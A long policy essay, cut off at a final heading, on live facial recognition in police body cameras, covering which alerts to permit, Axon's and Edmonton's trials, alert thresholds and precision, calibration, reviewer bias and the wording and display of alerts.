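Police forces can already send every officer a missing child's picture. Software that searches camera images for the child may improve on this most in a large crowd. It is reasonable to let the system report a match for a named child and a limited time, under this requirement: "The system shall search for a missing child only while the case is open, and shall delete the child's template when it closes." A tester can check this by closing a practice case and then walking the same child past the camera, which should produce no match.

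#### A warrant match

A valid warrant allows an officer to arrest the person it names, but the officer should first confirm the person's identity from a document, a date of birth or a recorded tattoo. A mistaken identification may lead to anything from a few minutes of awkward conversation to handcuffs or a drawn gun.

A remote reviewer can check a warrant match better than the officer alone. While the officer keeps the person in view, the reviewer can confirm that the warrant is still active, compare the pictures and look for a similar-looking brother. The force should allow warrant matches only for serious offences and only through a reviewer: "The officer shall receive a warrant match only after a reviewer has confirmed the warrant and recorded a comparison with the person's other details." Ordinary checks are enough for an unpaid fine. The Edmonton trial is a partial precedent because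 it included a separate list of 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant.

#### A "dangerous person" score

Edmonton's other list is almost nine times as long, with 6,341 people flagged for reasons such as "violent or assaultive", "armed and dangerous" or "escape risk". Kurt Martin, an acting superintendent, told the Associated Press that such alerts could in future help officers call for assistance when a potentially dangerous person is nearby. An officer can lawfully ask for backup or stand further away without grounds for suspicion.

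However, a score fails the other questions. If the score is high, nothing the officer sees in the next few seconds can prove that the person is not dangerous, and an officer who expects violence may approach in a way that provokes it. A low score can lead an officer to relax near someone with a knife. A reviewer cannot verify a score either, but can read the record behind it and pass on a dated fact, such as a conviction last year for assaulting an officer.

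The force should refuse the score and let a dispatcher relay the fact when it is relevant to a call. This keeps much of the safety benefit Martin describes, because the officer can still arrange backup. It also gives the officer something specific to weigh. In the EU, a force would also need legal advice on whether a score based on profiling breaches Article 5.

#### An instruction to use force

Under *Graham v. Connor* (1989), American courts judge force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene. An instruction from the system to use force cannot supply the facts that make force reasonable. An officer who had checked those facts independently would no longer need the instruction, and if the officer acted without checking, an error could kill someone. Having a remote reviewer approve the instruction would not make it safe, because the reviewer would see less of the scene than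 the officer does.

A camera could notice a gun before the officer does, which is a reason to consider an alert about the object. The officer can then look for it, though such an alert has its own risks. The software should never turn the observation into an order. The requirement should cover symbols and sounds as well as words: "The system shall not tell or advise an officer to use force, and shall not mark a person as a target." Testers can stage fights, surrenders and people holding phones or replica guns, and the system should fail if it produces even one prohibited output.

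### The argument over body cameras

Some critics would reject most of these outputs before asking any of the four questions. The digital rights group EFF would prefer a complete ban on police use of facial recognition, and at a minimum wants police to keep it off body cameras. It argues that the cameras could identify people who are protesting or walking past an officer, and link them to other personal data. Kate Robertson, a senior research associate at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called the Edmonton trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had observed in Canada, according to the lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026).

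Others would accept the technology with conditions. Webster wants clear tests of necessity and an overseer with powers of audit and inspection. Barry Friedman, a law professor who chaired Axon's AI ethics board, supports pilots in principle but first wants evidence of benefits, rigorous testing and a debate among local legislators. Motorola Solutions, Axon's main competitor, says it can add facial recognition to body cameras but has chosen not to use it for "proactive identification". It has not ruled out doing so later.

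Police and manufacturers reply that the technology finds people whom officers would otherwise miss and warns officers about danger. The Home Office credits fixed live cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including arrests of people wanted for rape and kidnap, and reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the previous year. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The fall in crime is weaker evidence of their benefit, because there is no comparison with similar areas that had no cameras. Since these cameras were fixed to the street, neither figure measures what a body camera would add.

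#### Axon's change of position

Axon has taken both sides of this argument. In its first report, in 2019, the company's ethics board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The board wanted much greater accuracy and equal performance across races, ethnicities and genders. It also asked for evidence of benefits and for democratic approval wherever police adopted the technology, and it would not endorse a product that users could customise completely. Axon held the feature back on the board's advice.

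In December 2025 Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, published *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, which explained why the company was returning to the technology (Smith, 2025). He argued that facial recognition had become much more accurate, that rules for overseeing it were clearer and that police continued to ask for it. He also cited a survey in which 78 percent of American adults believed it could help find missing people. That figure measures whether people expect the technology to work, and they can expect that without wanting it on every officer's camera.

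Smith's conditions are that a person must review every match, that Axon will tune the system to avoid wrong matches even if it misses some people on the list, and that standards will become stricter as use moves closer to real time. These conditions agree with much of what the board asked for, but "very low" error is not a testable number. Friedman wants Axon to publish its evaluations and objects to how the Edmonton trial went ahead.

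The board's demand for equal performance is particularly hard to meet. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Accuracy has probably improved since 2019, as Smith says, but that gives no reason to think the gap between groups has closed.

### What better accuracy would and would not answer

Facial recognition software that never matched a face to the wrong record would remove the objection about wrongful stops, at least where the records themselves were correct. It would also remove unequal error rates between racial groups, though police could still use the system more often in some neighbourhoods than in others. Enough accuracy should satisfy anyone who objects only to misidentification.

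Greater accuracy would worsen the loss of anonymity in public. A perfect system with a large enough database could tell an officer the name of every person at a demonstration, and fear of being identified could keep some people at home. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* says that the Metropolitan Police scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025. More precise alerts would not reduce the number of faces scanned.

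Police can reply that London's system does not record the name of everyone who passes, because it immediately and automatically deletes the biometric data of people who do not match. This protection is real, and a buyer can test it by searching the device and the server for templates after a trial run. But a later policy or update could change the deletion setting or the size of the watchlist. The ethics board's objection to fully customisable products addresses this risk. A manufacturer could, for example, build a missing-child function that cannot load any other list.

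Even an accurate match is a bad reason to stop someone who should not have been on the watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's earlier policy allowed watchlists to include victims and associates of other people on them, according to Big Brother Watch, and the force removed those categories in September 2024 after the legal challenge began.

These objections justify keeping general identification off body cameras for now, but they may not justify ruling out a narrow search for a missing child. Police can already find wanted people with cameras at a fixed place, where signs warn the public, trained staff review alerts and a senior officer has approved the location. A body camera goes wherever the officer goes, including into people's homes. The main additional benefit of identification on body cameras would be officer safety, but no field results on this appear to be public.

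## Setting the level at which the system alerts

Once a force has decided to allow an identification, it must choose the similarity score that triggers an alert. A good threshold depends on how many alerts will be correct at each score and on how people will respond to them.

### How many alerts will be right

Let s be the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist. Of everyone who passes, a fraction s × TPIR trigger a correct alert and a fraction (1 − s) × FPIR trigger a false one. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives the precision:

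precision = (s × TPIR) ÷ (s × TPIR + (1 − s) × FPIR)

Suppose 50 officers with body cameras each pass 200 faces in a shift, and 1 face in 10,000 belongs to someone on the list. The error rates come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which tested the software that Essex Police in England use with fixed cameras. At a threshold of 55, with 18,000 faces on the list, the software correctly matched 89 percent of the people who were on it (the TPIR) and falsely matched an estimated 0.017 percent of those who were not (the FPIR).

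Together the officers pass 10,000 faces per shift, one of which is on the list. They can expect 0.89 correct alerts and 1.7 false ones, so about 34 percent of alerts are correct. Each officer would get a false alert about once in 29 shifts and a correct one about once in 56. With so few alerts, officers would learn slowly from experience how often the system is wrong.

The TPIR may be much lower on the street. When University of Cambridge researchers sent paid actors past Essex cameras set at 55, the system identified 50.7 percent of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. At that TPIR, precision in the example falls to about 23 percent.

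A higher FPIR does more damage. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), guidance for British forces, suggests a false alert rate of no more than 1 in 1,000 in most scenarios. A system at this limit would give the 50 officers ten false alerts per shift, and with a TPIR of 89 percent, only about 8 percent of alerts would be right. A force that wants most alerts to be right must therefore require a minimum precision as well as limit false alerts per face.

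Even the 34 percent precision is a rough estimate. The laboratory ran about 4,000 passes by volunteers against a list of 180,000 faces, got seven false alerts, and divided the rate by ten to estimate it for a list of 18,000. The standard error of that rate is about three-quarters of the rate. In the example, one standard error in either direction gives 0.4 to 3 false alerts per shift, which corresponds to a precision of 69 to 23 percent. Buyers should ask for the number of false alerts behind any rate they receive.

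All seven false alerts came from three people. Someone who lives on an officer's beat and resembles a person on the list could trigger repeated alerts. It would be better to replace the photograph on the list or raise the threshold for that entry than to block the repeats by storing the resident's template. Storing it would mean that the police keep biometric data on somebody they have no reason to look for.

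#### A check against results from Essex

Essex Police's recent results look far better than the example. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement that the cameras scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, none of them false. The laboratory's rate for a list of 18,000 would have led to about 62 false alerts.

A shorter list, better photographs or newer software could explain much of the gap. Police also intervened after only 143 of the alerts, and the announcement does not explain how anyone confirmed the other 30.

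If all 173 alerts were correct, between about 1 in 1,800 and 1 in 1,000 of the faces belonged to someone on the list, depending on which TPIR applies. That is five to ten times the share in the example. Police can choose a fixed site because they expect wanted people there, while a patrol officer passes whoever is on the street. A body camera could therefore have much lower precision than a fixed camera, even if its software and pictures were just as good.

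### How the size of the watchlist changes the result

If each comparison has the same chance q of a false match, searching a list of N faces has an FPIR of 1 − (1 − q)^N. When this rate is small, it is almost exactly N × q, so doubling the list doubles the false alerts.

Edmonton's two lists together contain about 7,000 people. With 7,000 faces instead of 18,000, the FPIR in the example falls to about 0.0066 percent. The 50 officers would then get 0.66 false alerts per shift, and precision would rise to 57 percent. These figures are not a forecast for Edmonton, because Axon has declined to name the supplier of its face-matching software, according to the Daily Herald.

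The improvement also depends on which names the force removes, because the calculation assumes that one person on the list still walks past. If the force deleted 11,000 names at random, it would lose correct alerts at the same rate as false ones, and precision would stay at 34 percent. Precision rises when the force removes entries with expired warrants and people whom officers are unlikely to meet, such as those in prison or living abroad.

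The number of false alerts depends more on the number of photographs than on the number of people in them. The laboratory's 180,000 photographs showed about 116,000 people, because some people had several custody records. Several photographs of one person can help the system find that person, but 7,000 people with three photographs each would produce about as many false alerts as 21,000 people with one each.

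Adding photographs to a list makes an existing threshold less suitable. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews research which found that wrong matches score higher as the list grows, while the scores of correct matches hardly change. A force can guard against this with the requirement "The system shall refuse to load more photographs than the number for which the force approved the threshold." A tester can check it by trying to load one photograph over that number.

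The number of false matches also depends on who is on the list, because some faces produce more of them than others. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) suggests that a force could assess a list before use by running volunteers' photographs against it.

### Why a body camera may do worse

A camera on an officer's chest films most faces from below, often from the side, and moves with every step. In the dark it must either use a longer exposure, which blurs anything that moves, or amplify a weak signal, which makes the picture grainy. The laboratory's footage came from fixed cameras on bright, sunny days, and the photographs on the list were taken the same day. In Edmonton, police limited their trial to daylight hours. *BWCFace* (2020) counted only a handful of studies of face recognition with body-worn cameras.

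Poor pictures reduce the TPIR because the right person's score falls below the threshold. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold using sharp photographs and then reduced the search images to 14 by 14 pixels. At that size, the system accepted fewer than 2 percent of the people who were on the list. Lowering the threshold to suit the small images recovered about two-thirds of them, but the system then wrongly accepted 28 to 38 percent of people who were not on it.

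Those images were extreme, with about five pixels between the eyes, whereas the London system that Mansfield tested ignored faces with fewer than 60. But the experiment shows how a force could end up with a higher FPIR as well. If the system finds almost nobody in a night-time trial, the force will be under pressure to lower the threshold or accept poorer images of faces. When Mansfield relaxed the London system's face-quality settings, the TPIR rose from 85 to 89 percent, and the FPIR against a list of 178,000 rose from 0.25 to 0.30 percent.

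Crowds cause a similar problem. Mansfield found a TPIR of 91 percent when 70 or fewer people a minute walked towards the camera and 85 percent when there were more. On the busiest day the rate was 77 percent for people shorter than 170 centimetres, probably because taller people hid them. A chest camera is lower than a camera on a van, so a crowd is likely to hide more people from it.

Instead of using a threshold, Pangelinan and colleagues propose running ten versions of the software and accepting a match only if all ten select the same person. When all ten agreed on a name for someone who was on the list, the name was right at least 97 percent of the time, even with the smallest images. But they also agreed on a name for about 2 percent of the people who were not on the list, which would mean some 200 false alerts per shift in the example. The method may help an investigator with one blurred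 picture, but it cannot replace a threshold for scanning crowds.

A safer requirement is that "the system shall not compare a face that is smaller, darker or more blurred than the faces in the test that set the threshold." The watchlist needs a similar rule. Essex Police blamed most of their false positives on poor photographs uploaded to the system, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). The system now rejects such photographs.

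### Turning a score into a probability

A higher similarity score is stronger evidence than a lower one, but the scores are not probabilities. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) explains that only their order has meaning. Two scores that are close together can therefore represent very different strengths of evidence.

Calibration turns scores into probabilities. *FairCal* (2021) defines a system as calibrated if the matches it gives a 70 percent probability are right 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To calibrate a system, testers need many pairs of images for which they already know whether both images show the same person. They record the system's score for each pair and fit a curve that gives the share of true matches at each score.

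The pairs should resemble those the system will compare in use, with frames from officers' cameras, by day and by night, and photographs as old as those on the watchlist. The testers also need to know what share of passers-by are on the list. If half the pairs in the test are true matches, the curve will be far too optimistic for a street where only 1 face in 10,000 is on the list.

The usual way to allow for this is to calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares how often a result occurs for the right person and for a stranger. In the example, an alert at 55 or above is about 5,200 times as likely for someone on the list as for someone who is not. Before the alert, the odds that a passer-by is on the list are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 5,200 gives about 0.52 to 1, which is the same 34 percent probability as before.

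This figure is an average over strong and weak alerts. The laboratory's results at different thresholds allow a rough calibration by score, again for 10,000 faces, one of them on a list of 18,000:

| Score | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 50 | 0.021 | 6.8 | 0.3% |
| 50 to 55 | 0.024 | 3.5 | 0.7% |
| 55 to 60 | 0.026 | 1.2 | 2% |
| 60 or more | 0.867 | 0.5 | 63% |

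An alert that scores 57 is therefore much weaker than the 34 percent average suggests, and one that scores 70 is much stronger. The bottom row is based on only two false alerts, both from the same person, so a force would need a far larger test before relying on that row. Edmonton's trial could supply suitable data because the 50 or so officers did not know when the software had made a match, and staff were to analyse the results later at the station.

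A single curve may not suit every group. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) tested seven systems and found that one shared calibration exaggerated the evidence for some ethnic groups and understated it for others. On average, the errors for the groups at the two extremes differed by more than a factor of five. Adjusting for image quality made one system's results more accurate overall but left this gap unchanged.

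### When a match is worth acting on

Let P be the probability that a match is right, B the benefit of acting on a correct match and C the harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting does more good than harm, on average, when P × B is greater than (1 − P) × C. Rearranging gives the rule:

act only if P > C ÷ (B + C)

Doctors use the same reasoning. *The threshold model revisited* describes a model in which a doctor treats a patient only when the probability of disease is above the point at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

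The same match can justify one police action and not another, because C depends on what happens to the person if the match is wrong. The ratios in this table are illustrations, and a force would have to choose its own:

| Action | Harm if wrong, compared with benefit if right | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remote second look | C = B/4 | 20% |
| Approach and speak, with no power to detain | C = B | 50% |
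| Stop | C = 4B | 80% |
| Arrest | C = 19B | 95% |

These probabilities are in addition to the legal tests.

The average alert in the example has a 34 percent chance of being correct, which justifies only a second look. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that commercial software had matched, some of them wrongly. At the strictest setting, the volunteers accepted 67 percent of the true matches and 21 percent of the false ones. In the example, reviewers with those rates would pass on 0.60 correct and 0.36 false alerts per shift, so about 63 percent of the alerts that reached officers would be correct. That would justify approaching the person but not stopping them. A document or a date of birth could then supply the rest of the evidence.

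Real reviewers could do better or worse than the volunteers. Training probably helps, but the volunteers had sharp, well-lit photographs and did not know what the software had decided. A reviewer who knows the system has found a match is at risk of automation bias.

A strict threshold also makes the reviewer's job harder, since only the closest look-alikes get through. The volunteers wrongly accepted about 9 percent of false matches at the loosest setting and 21 percent at the strictest. But the software makes roughly a hundred times fewer false matches at the strictest setting, which far outweighs the reviewers' extra mistakes. A force should therefore keep the strict threshold and test reviewers on the false matches it lets through. It should run that test with the software it plans to buy, because results also varied between algorithms of similar accuracy.

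### The advice to Essex Police

Essex Police had to choose a threshold after receiving the results of the two tests of their system. Their document *Live Facial Recognition* summarises the advice of Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser. He advised against going below 50 without an exceptional operational need, and against going above 55 because the system might miss offenders who threaten the public. He said the force could go down to 51, but that the 1.7 percent gain in identifications was "not necessarily worth" a 0.23 percent increase in false alarms. The force kept the threshold at 55.

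Taylor had good reason to doubt a threshold of 51. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because the 1.7 percent applies to the few passers-by who are on the list and the 0.23 percent to everyone else. The 0.23 percent also appears to come from the laboratory's list of 180,000 faces, so for 18,000 faces the increase would be about 0.023 percent. In the example, lowering the threshold to 51 would add 2.3 false alerts per shift and only 0.017 correct ones, or about 135 false alerts for each extra person found. If 1 passer-by in 1,000 were on the list, there would still be about 14 false alerts for each extra person found.

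His advice against going above 55 is harder to apply to patrol officers. In the example, raising the threshold to 60 would prevent about 46 false alerts for each correct alert lost. If a false alert took only 30 seconds of a reviewer's time, 46 of them would take 23 minutes, which is worth spending to find a dangerous person. But reviewers who accepted 21 percent of false matches would send officers towards about ten wrong people for every right one.

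At a fixed site where 1 passer-by in 1,000 is on the list, the same change would prevent fewer than five false alerts for each correct one lost. The case for 55 is stronger there, especially if Essex's report of no false matches is accurate. A force that used 55 for its body cameras would be relying on a judgement made about different streets.

### Who should choose the values

The College of Policing leaves the acceptable number of false alerts to the force's senior responsible officer, who is accountable for the system and therefore for this decision. However, arrests count in that officer's favour, while a mistaken stop harms somebody else. Manufacturers have a weaker claim to set the alert threshold, although their default applies unless somebody changes it. Officers on patrol should not be able to change the threshold, because an officer hoping for an alert could lower it until one appeared.

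It would be better to separate the value judgement from the measurement. A police board or local council could set the ratio of C to B for each action, after hearing from people stopped by mistake and from victims of crime. Test staff would then work out which threshold meets the required probability, and the senior officer would approve it. The ratio should differ between lists, because finding a missing child is worth more than finding someone with an unpaid fine. In Essex, the independent ethics committee recommended regular testing and settings that suit the local community.

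Any threshold implies a value for the harm of a wrongful stop, even if nobody has stated it. Publishing that value makes it harder to hide a later change to the threshold when the system produces fewer leads than investigators want. The reversal of a stricter threshold on the UK Police National Database illustrates the pressure to make such changes. The requirement could read: "The force shall publish the minimum probability for each action and the evidence that its threshold meets that minimum, and shall repeat the test whenever the software, cameras or watchlist size changes."

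## Showing a possible match and its uncertainty

An officer who receives an alert will usually compare the person's face with the stored photograph. This comparison is not independent of the software, because the officer already knows the software's result and some strangers whose faces the software matches also look alike to people. It therefore adds less evidence than an independent check, which could add a good deal to a match that is only 34 percent likely to be right, as the average alert was in the patrol example.

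### How a stated match changes judgement

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. The volunteers had no time limit and rated how certain they were that each pair showed the same person, on a seven-point scale. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed either to a computer or to another human. The analysis covers the 343 volunteers who also judged two easy celebrity pairs correctly.

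With no label, volunteers wrongly accepted 19 percent of the pairs that showed two different people. They accepted 25 percent of these pairs when the label was "same" and 17 percent when it was "different". The labels moved the average rating by only 0.39 of a point, but that was enough to change decisions on some borderline pairs. Volunteers could tell true pairs from false ones about as well with labels as without, but they needed less resemblance to accept a pair labelled "same". More of them distrusted other people's judgement than distrusted computers, yet labels from either source influenced them equally, so a general warning not to trust the software may achieve little.

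The volunteers accepted 72 percent of true pairs labelled "same" and 70 percent of unlabelled ones. If these rates applied to the patrol example, looking at the face without the label would raise the probability of a correct match from 34 to 66 percent, and looking with the label would raise it to 60 percent. Looking is worthwhile, but neither probability reaches the 80 percent the example required for a stop.

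### People who did worse than the system they were checking

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five online experiments with members of the British public, with 38 to 53 people in each group. Participants judged whether the faces in 84 pairs matched, first without help and then for another 84 pairs with answers from a simulated system. In the first experiment, the system was right 97.6 percent of the time, and participants knew this. Their accuracy rose from 75.5 to 83.5 percent with its help, an average gain of 0.9 standard deviations. They would have scored 97.6 percent by copying every answer, but they overruled many correct answers and accepted some wrong ones.

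In another experiment, the researchers made the system give wrong answers on pairs that about nine in ten people or more had judged correctly without help, and accuracy on those pairs still fell. So a reviewer may miss even an error that looks obvious. But people did not follow the system blindly. When it was right only 55 percent of the time, they were as accurate as they were without it, even if nobody had told them how often it was wrong.

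These results come from tests in which half the pairs were true matches and the better systems were nearly always right, so they don't justify removing the human check on patrol. There, about two alerts in three are wrong, and even a mediocre reviewer can improve on that.

The reviewer's mistakes also only partly overlap with the software's. Carragher and Hancock found that a real system's similarity scores predicted fairly well which pairs of the same person people would recognise (correlation 0.56), but only weakly which pairs of different people would fool them (−0.27). People may therefore catch some of the software's false matches, although the strangers who trigger alerts are the closest look-alikes.

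### When wrong matches are rare

At a fixed site where nearly every alert is right, reviewers may get into the habit of accepting them. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed 110 Londoners 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of which were mismatches. Participants judged each pair without help, then again after seeing the output of a real face recognition system that made no errors on these faces. One group saw a similarity score and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch".

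The output improved both groups' ability to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones by a similar, large amount (a partial eta squared of 0.60, on a scale where 1 would mean that it explained all the remaining variation). But the group that saw only "match" or "mismatch" leaned more towards answering "match" (0.08 on the same scale). This lean also appeared in the judgements they made before seeing the output for a pair, so asking reviewers for their own view first will not remove a habit formed from earlier alerts.

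*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compared sets with 50, 10 and 5 percent mismatches. The 78 participants leaned towards "match" when mismatches were rare, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. The 10 and 5 percent sets contained only four and two mismatches, so the study was a weak test of whether people miss more mismatches when they are rare.

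### Asking for a judgement first

A second paper by the same research group, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people rely less on a system when they see its answer later. In the study, 86 people in Germany judged each pair of faces before seeing any advice. The system, which was right 92.5 percent of the time, gave its answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and they could then change their minds.

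Participants kept a correct answer 84 percent of the time when the system wrongly disagreed, and kept a wrong answer 41 percent of the time when the system was right. Overall accuracy was 93.2 percent, not significantly different from when they saw the advice alongside the faces.

In about a quarter of the system's errors, the participant had already made the same mistake, so no disagreement prompted a second look. With these cases included, participants ended up sharing the system's errors slightly more often than when they saw its advice from the start. Even when a reviewer and the software agree, someone still needs to check evidence other than the face.

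Letting people request advice did not improve overall accuracy either. In a separate experiment with 80 people, participants asked for advice on about 27 percent of pairs. They followed it more readily than advice that appeared automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure.

### From volunteers to officers

The participants in these experiments were students, paid volunteers and other members of the public. The pairs in Mueller and colleagues and in both sets of experiments by Kokje and colleagues showed only men. Participants looked at cropped photographs in safety, usually for as long as they liked, while an officer may have a blurred picture, a few seconds and someone shouting nearby. Howard and colleagues expect time pressure to make people less likely to catch a false match. But an officer can also judge the person's height, hear their voice and ask their date of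 birth.

The experiments are good evidence that stating a match biases people towards accepting it, but they don't show how strong that bias will be in an officer under stress. A police force can measure this by repeating the label experiment with its own officers during a staged argument or just after a sprint.

### What an overlay costs in attention

*Exploring the Design Space of Optical See-through AR Head-Mounted Displays* (Zhang, Hartung and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 26 American firefighters, paramedics and police officers who had tried Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset. Fourteen liked not having to look back and forth between a handheld screen and their surroundings, but ten reported problems with the field of view. Graphics disappeared when they tilted their heads, and the headset's lower edge blocked part of their view below, which could hide someone's hands from a police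 officer.

The interviewees also wanted different amounts of emphasis for different jobs. A firefighter lost in smoke needs bold arrows, while an ambulance driver needs faint ones that don't block the view of the road. Several asked for information in layers that they could switch off. Five worried about how the public would react to the headset. One explained that "people want to be able to see your eyes," which matters when an officer is trying to calm somebody down.

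These are opinions formed during a short trial, and eight of the 26 saw the graphics only on video. The review by Argo and colleagues does not show whether an earpiece would be better than glasses, because it covered only systems with visual graphics and did not grade the quality of the studies it included.

A cautious requirement would read, "During an encounter, the glasses shall show no more than one marker and no text, and shall leave the person's hands and waist in clear view." A tester can check this by filming through the lens while actors move. The drawback is that officers must look at a phone or listen to the control room for details.

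### Requirements for the display

An alert should make clear that the software has found a resemblance. The requirement could read, "Every alert shall begin with 'possible resemblance', and no name shall appear without those words." A name alone encourages the officer to open with "Are you Mark Ellery?" when "What's your name?" would be a better test. This wording slows identification when the match is right. Officers may also stop noticing words they hear every time, so the force should ask them after exercises what they thought the alert meant.

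A reviewer cannot check a match without seeing the images the software compared: "The alert shall show the stored photograph, with its date, beside the camera image and at the same size." But comparing the faces takes time, and a strong but coincidental resemblance can persuade the reviewer. The pictures should appear on a control-room screen or a phone, where they will not block the officer's view of the person they are watching.

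If an image is too poor to compare, the system should abstain: "When an officer searches with an image below the tested quality, the display shall read 'no comparison made' and show no name, score or colour." In live scanning, showing this message for every blurred passer-by would clutter the display, so the system should count these faces in a log instead. Abstaining means missing some wanted people, and at night it could mean missing most of them, but the force could at least see from the log how many faces the system was unable to compare.

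A system can also abstain when a score is just above the threshold. Kokje and colleagues noticed that their system's errors clustered near its threshold, although there were only 14 errors. Abstaining just above the threshold has the same effect as raising it, which removed far more false alerts than correct ones in the patrol example.

A reviewer should record a judgement before seeing the software's answer. An alert already reveals that the software has found a match, so the force should mix in pairs that it knows to be different people: "At least half the pairs a reviewer sees shall be known non-matches, and the reviewer shall answer 'same', 'different' or 'cannot tell' before the name or score appears." The force can also use these decoys to measure how often each reviewer accepts a false match. Decoys take up staff time, but the 50 officers in the example generate fewer than three alerts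 per shift, so the extra work would be small. A bigger drawback is that reviewers who have committed themselves to an answer will reject some correct matches.

Alerts should go to that reviewer before they reach the officer, and "trained" should mean that the reviewer has passed a test. Carragher and Hancock cite research in which passport officers were no better on average than untrained people, with individual scores ranging from 57 to 95 percent. Self-assessment is a poor substitute for a test, since participants in Mueller and colleagues' study had only a weak sense of their own accuracy. The requirement could be: "Only staff who have passed a face-matching test with this system in the past year shall release an alert." The force would have to pay the reviewers' salaries, and the review would delay every alert.

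The system also needs a rule for withdrawing alerts. The cases of the woman whom Mobile Fortify matched to two different names, and of Shaun Thompson, whom officers questioned despite their doubts, show what can happen without one. The requirement reads: "When a second image, a document or a reviewer contradicts the match, the system shall withdraw the alert from every device within five seconds and announce the withdrawal aloud." Removing the picture alone may not be enough, because people often keep a mistaken view even after seeing advice against it. The drawback of withdrawal is that a wanted man with a convincing false document may walk away, although an officer with specific reasons to think the document is false can still act on them.

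The system must never present the absence of an alert as clearance: "The system shall not display a green box, a tick or any other sign that a person is safe or not wanted." When actors tested the Essex cameras, the system identified only about half of those on the list. At that rate, the absence of an alert lowers the chance that a passer-by is on the list only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 20,000, and it gives no information about dangerous people who are not on the list. A "different" label also made volunteers in the study by Howard and colleagues accept fewer true matches. Officers lose some reassurance under this rule. They still need to know whether the camera is working, and a single status light can show this without referring to anyone in view.

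### A percentage, a word or nothing

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether showing a similarity score helps. Carragher and Hancock added one to the system's "same" or "different" answer and found no significant benefit. In a similar experiment by Kokje and colleagues with 75 people, accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points. Participants became more certain of their answers but no better at rejecting the system's errors.

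The score was more useful in Mueller and colleagues' study, where it appeared without a verdict. Participants who saw the score changed their confidence a lot when it was far from the cut-off and only a little when it was close. Those who saw only "match" or "mismatch" changed their confidence by about the same amount for every pair, which left them overconfident about the hard pairs. Kokje and colleagues suggest that a score beside a verdict strengthens belief in the verdict, while a score alone makes people weigh the evidence. This is plausible, but the system in the London experiment made no errors, so it could not show whether a score helps people catch errors.

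All these numbers were similarity scores, which officers could easily mistake for probabilities, reading "71 percent similar" as a 71 percent chance of being right. A general statement about the system's reliability is no substitute for the probability that a particular match is right. Kokje and colleagues told 94 students that the same system was 95 percent accurate, 70 percent accurate or of unknown accuracy, and found no significant difference in performance between the three descriptions.

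Reviewers have time to use a calibrated frequency, such as "about 1 in 3 alerts like this is right". The force should base this figure on its own tests and show it after reviewers have recorded their own judgement. An officer on the street can read a word more quickly, but one person may take "likely" to mean 55 percent and another 90. It would be safer to use only two phrases and tie each to an action. "Possible resemblance" would mean that the officer could talk to the person. "Identity confirmed" would mean that a document or fingerprint had established who the person was, and the officer would then decide whether there were lawful grounds for arrest.

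Under this scheme, officers lose the distinction between a fairly strong match and a very strong one, but the reviewer can use it when deciding whether to release the alert. Giving officers no indication of certainty would be worse, because they would have to guess how much weight each alert deserves.

### The same alert, written twice

Suppose an officer on patrol passes a man whom the software matches to a suspect wanted for burglary. Suppose also that the force's tests show such alerts are right 34 percent of the time.

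In the poor version, a red box appears around the man half a second later with the words "MATCH: MARK ELLERY. WANTED. HIGH CONFIDENCE", and the device buzzes. The text covers his chest and one of his hands. The officer doesn't know what Ellery is wanted for, how old the photograph is or what "high confidence" means.

In the better version, a reviewer checks the match before the officer hears anything. The reviewer sees the two photographs among several decoys, without a name or score, and judges that they show the same person. The screen then shows the record and the message "Before review, about 1 in 3 of these alerts is right". The reviewer confirms that the warrant is active and looks for a brother, a recorded height and any tattoos. If this takes 40 seconds and the man is still in view, the officer hears: "Possible resemblance, unconfirmed. Man, grey jacket, ticket machines. Burglary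 warrant. Speak only."

As in the patrol example, a reviewed alert justifies a conversation but not a stop. The officer's phone shows the photographs but hides the name until the man has had a chance to give his own. If he gives a different name and a document supports it, the reviewer withdraws the alert and the officer hears "Alert withdrawn". If the man leaves before the review ends, the alert expires, because a late description could send the officer after somebody else in a grey jacket.

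### If the officer is in danger

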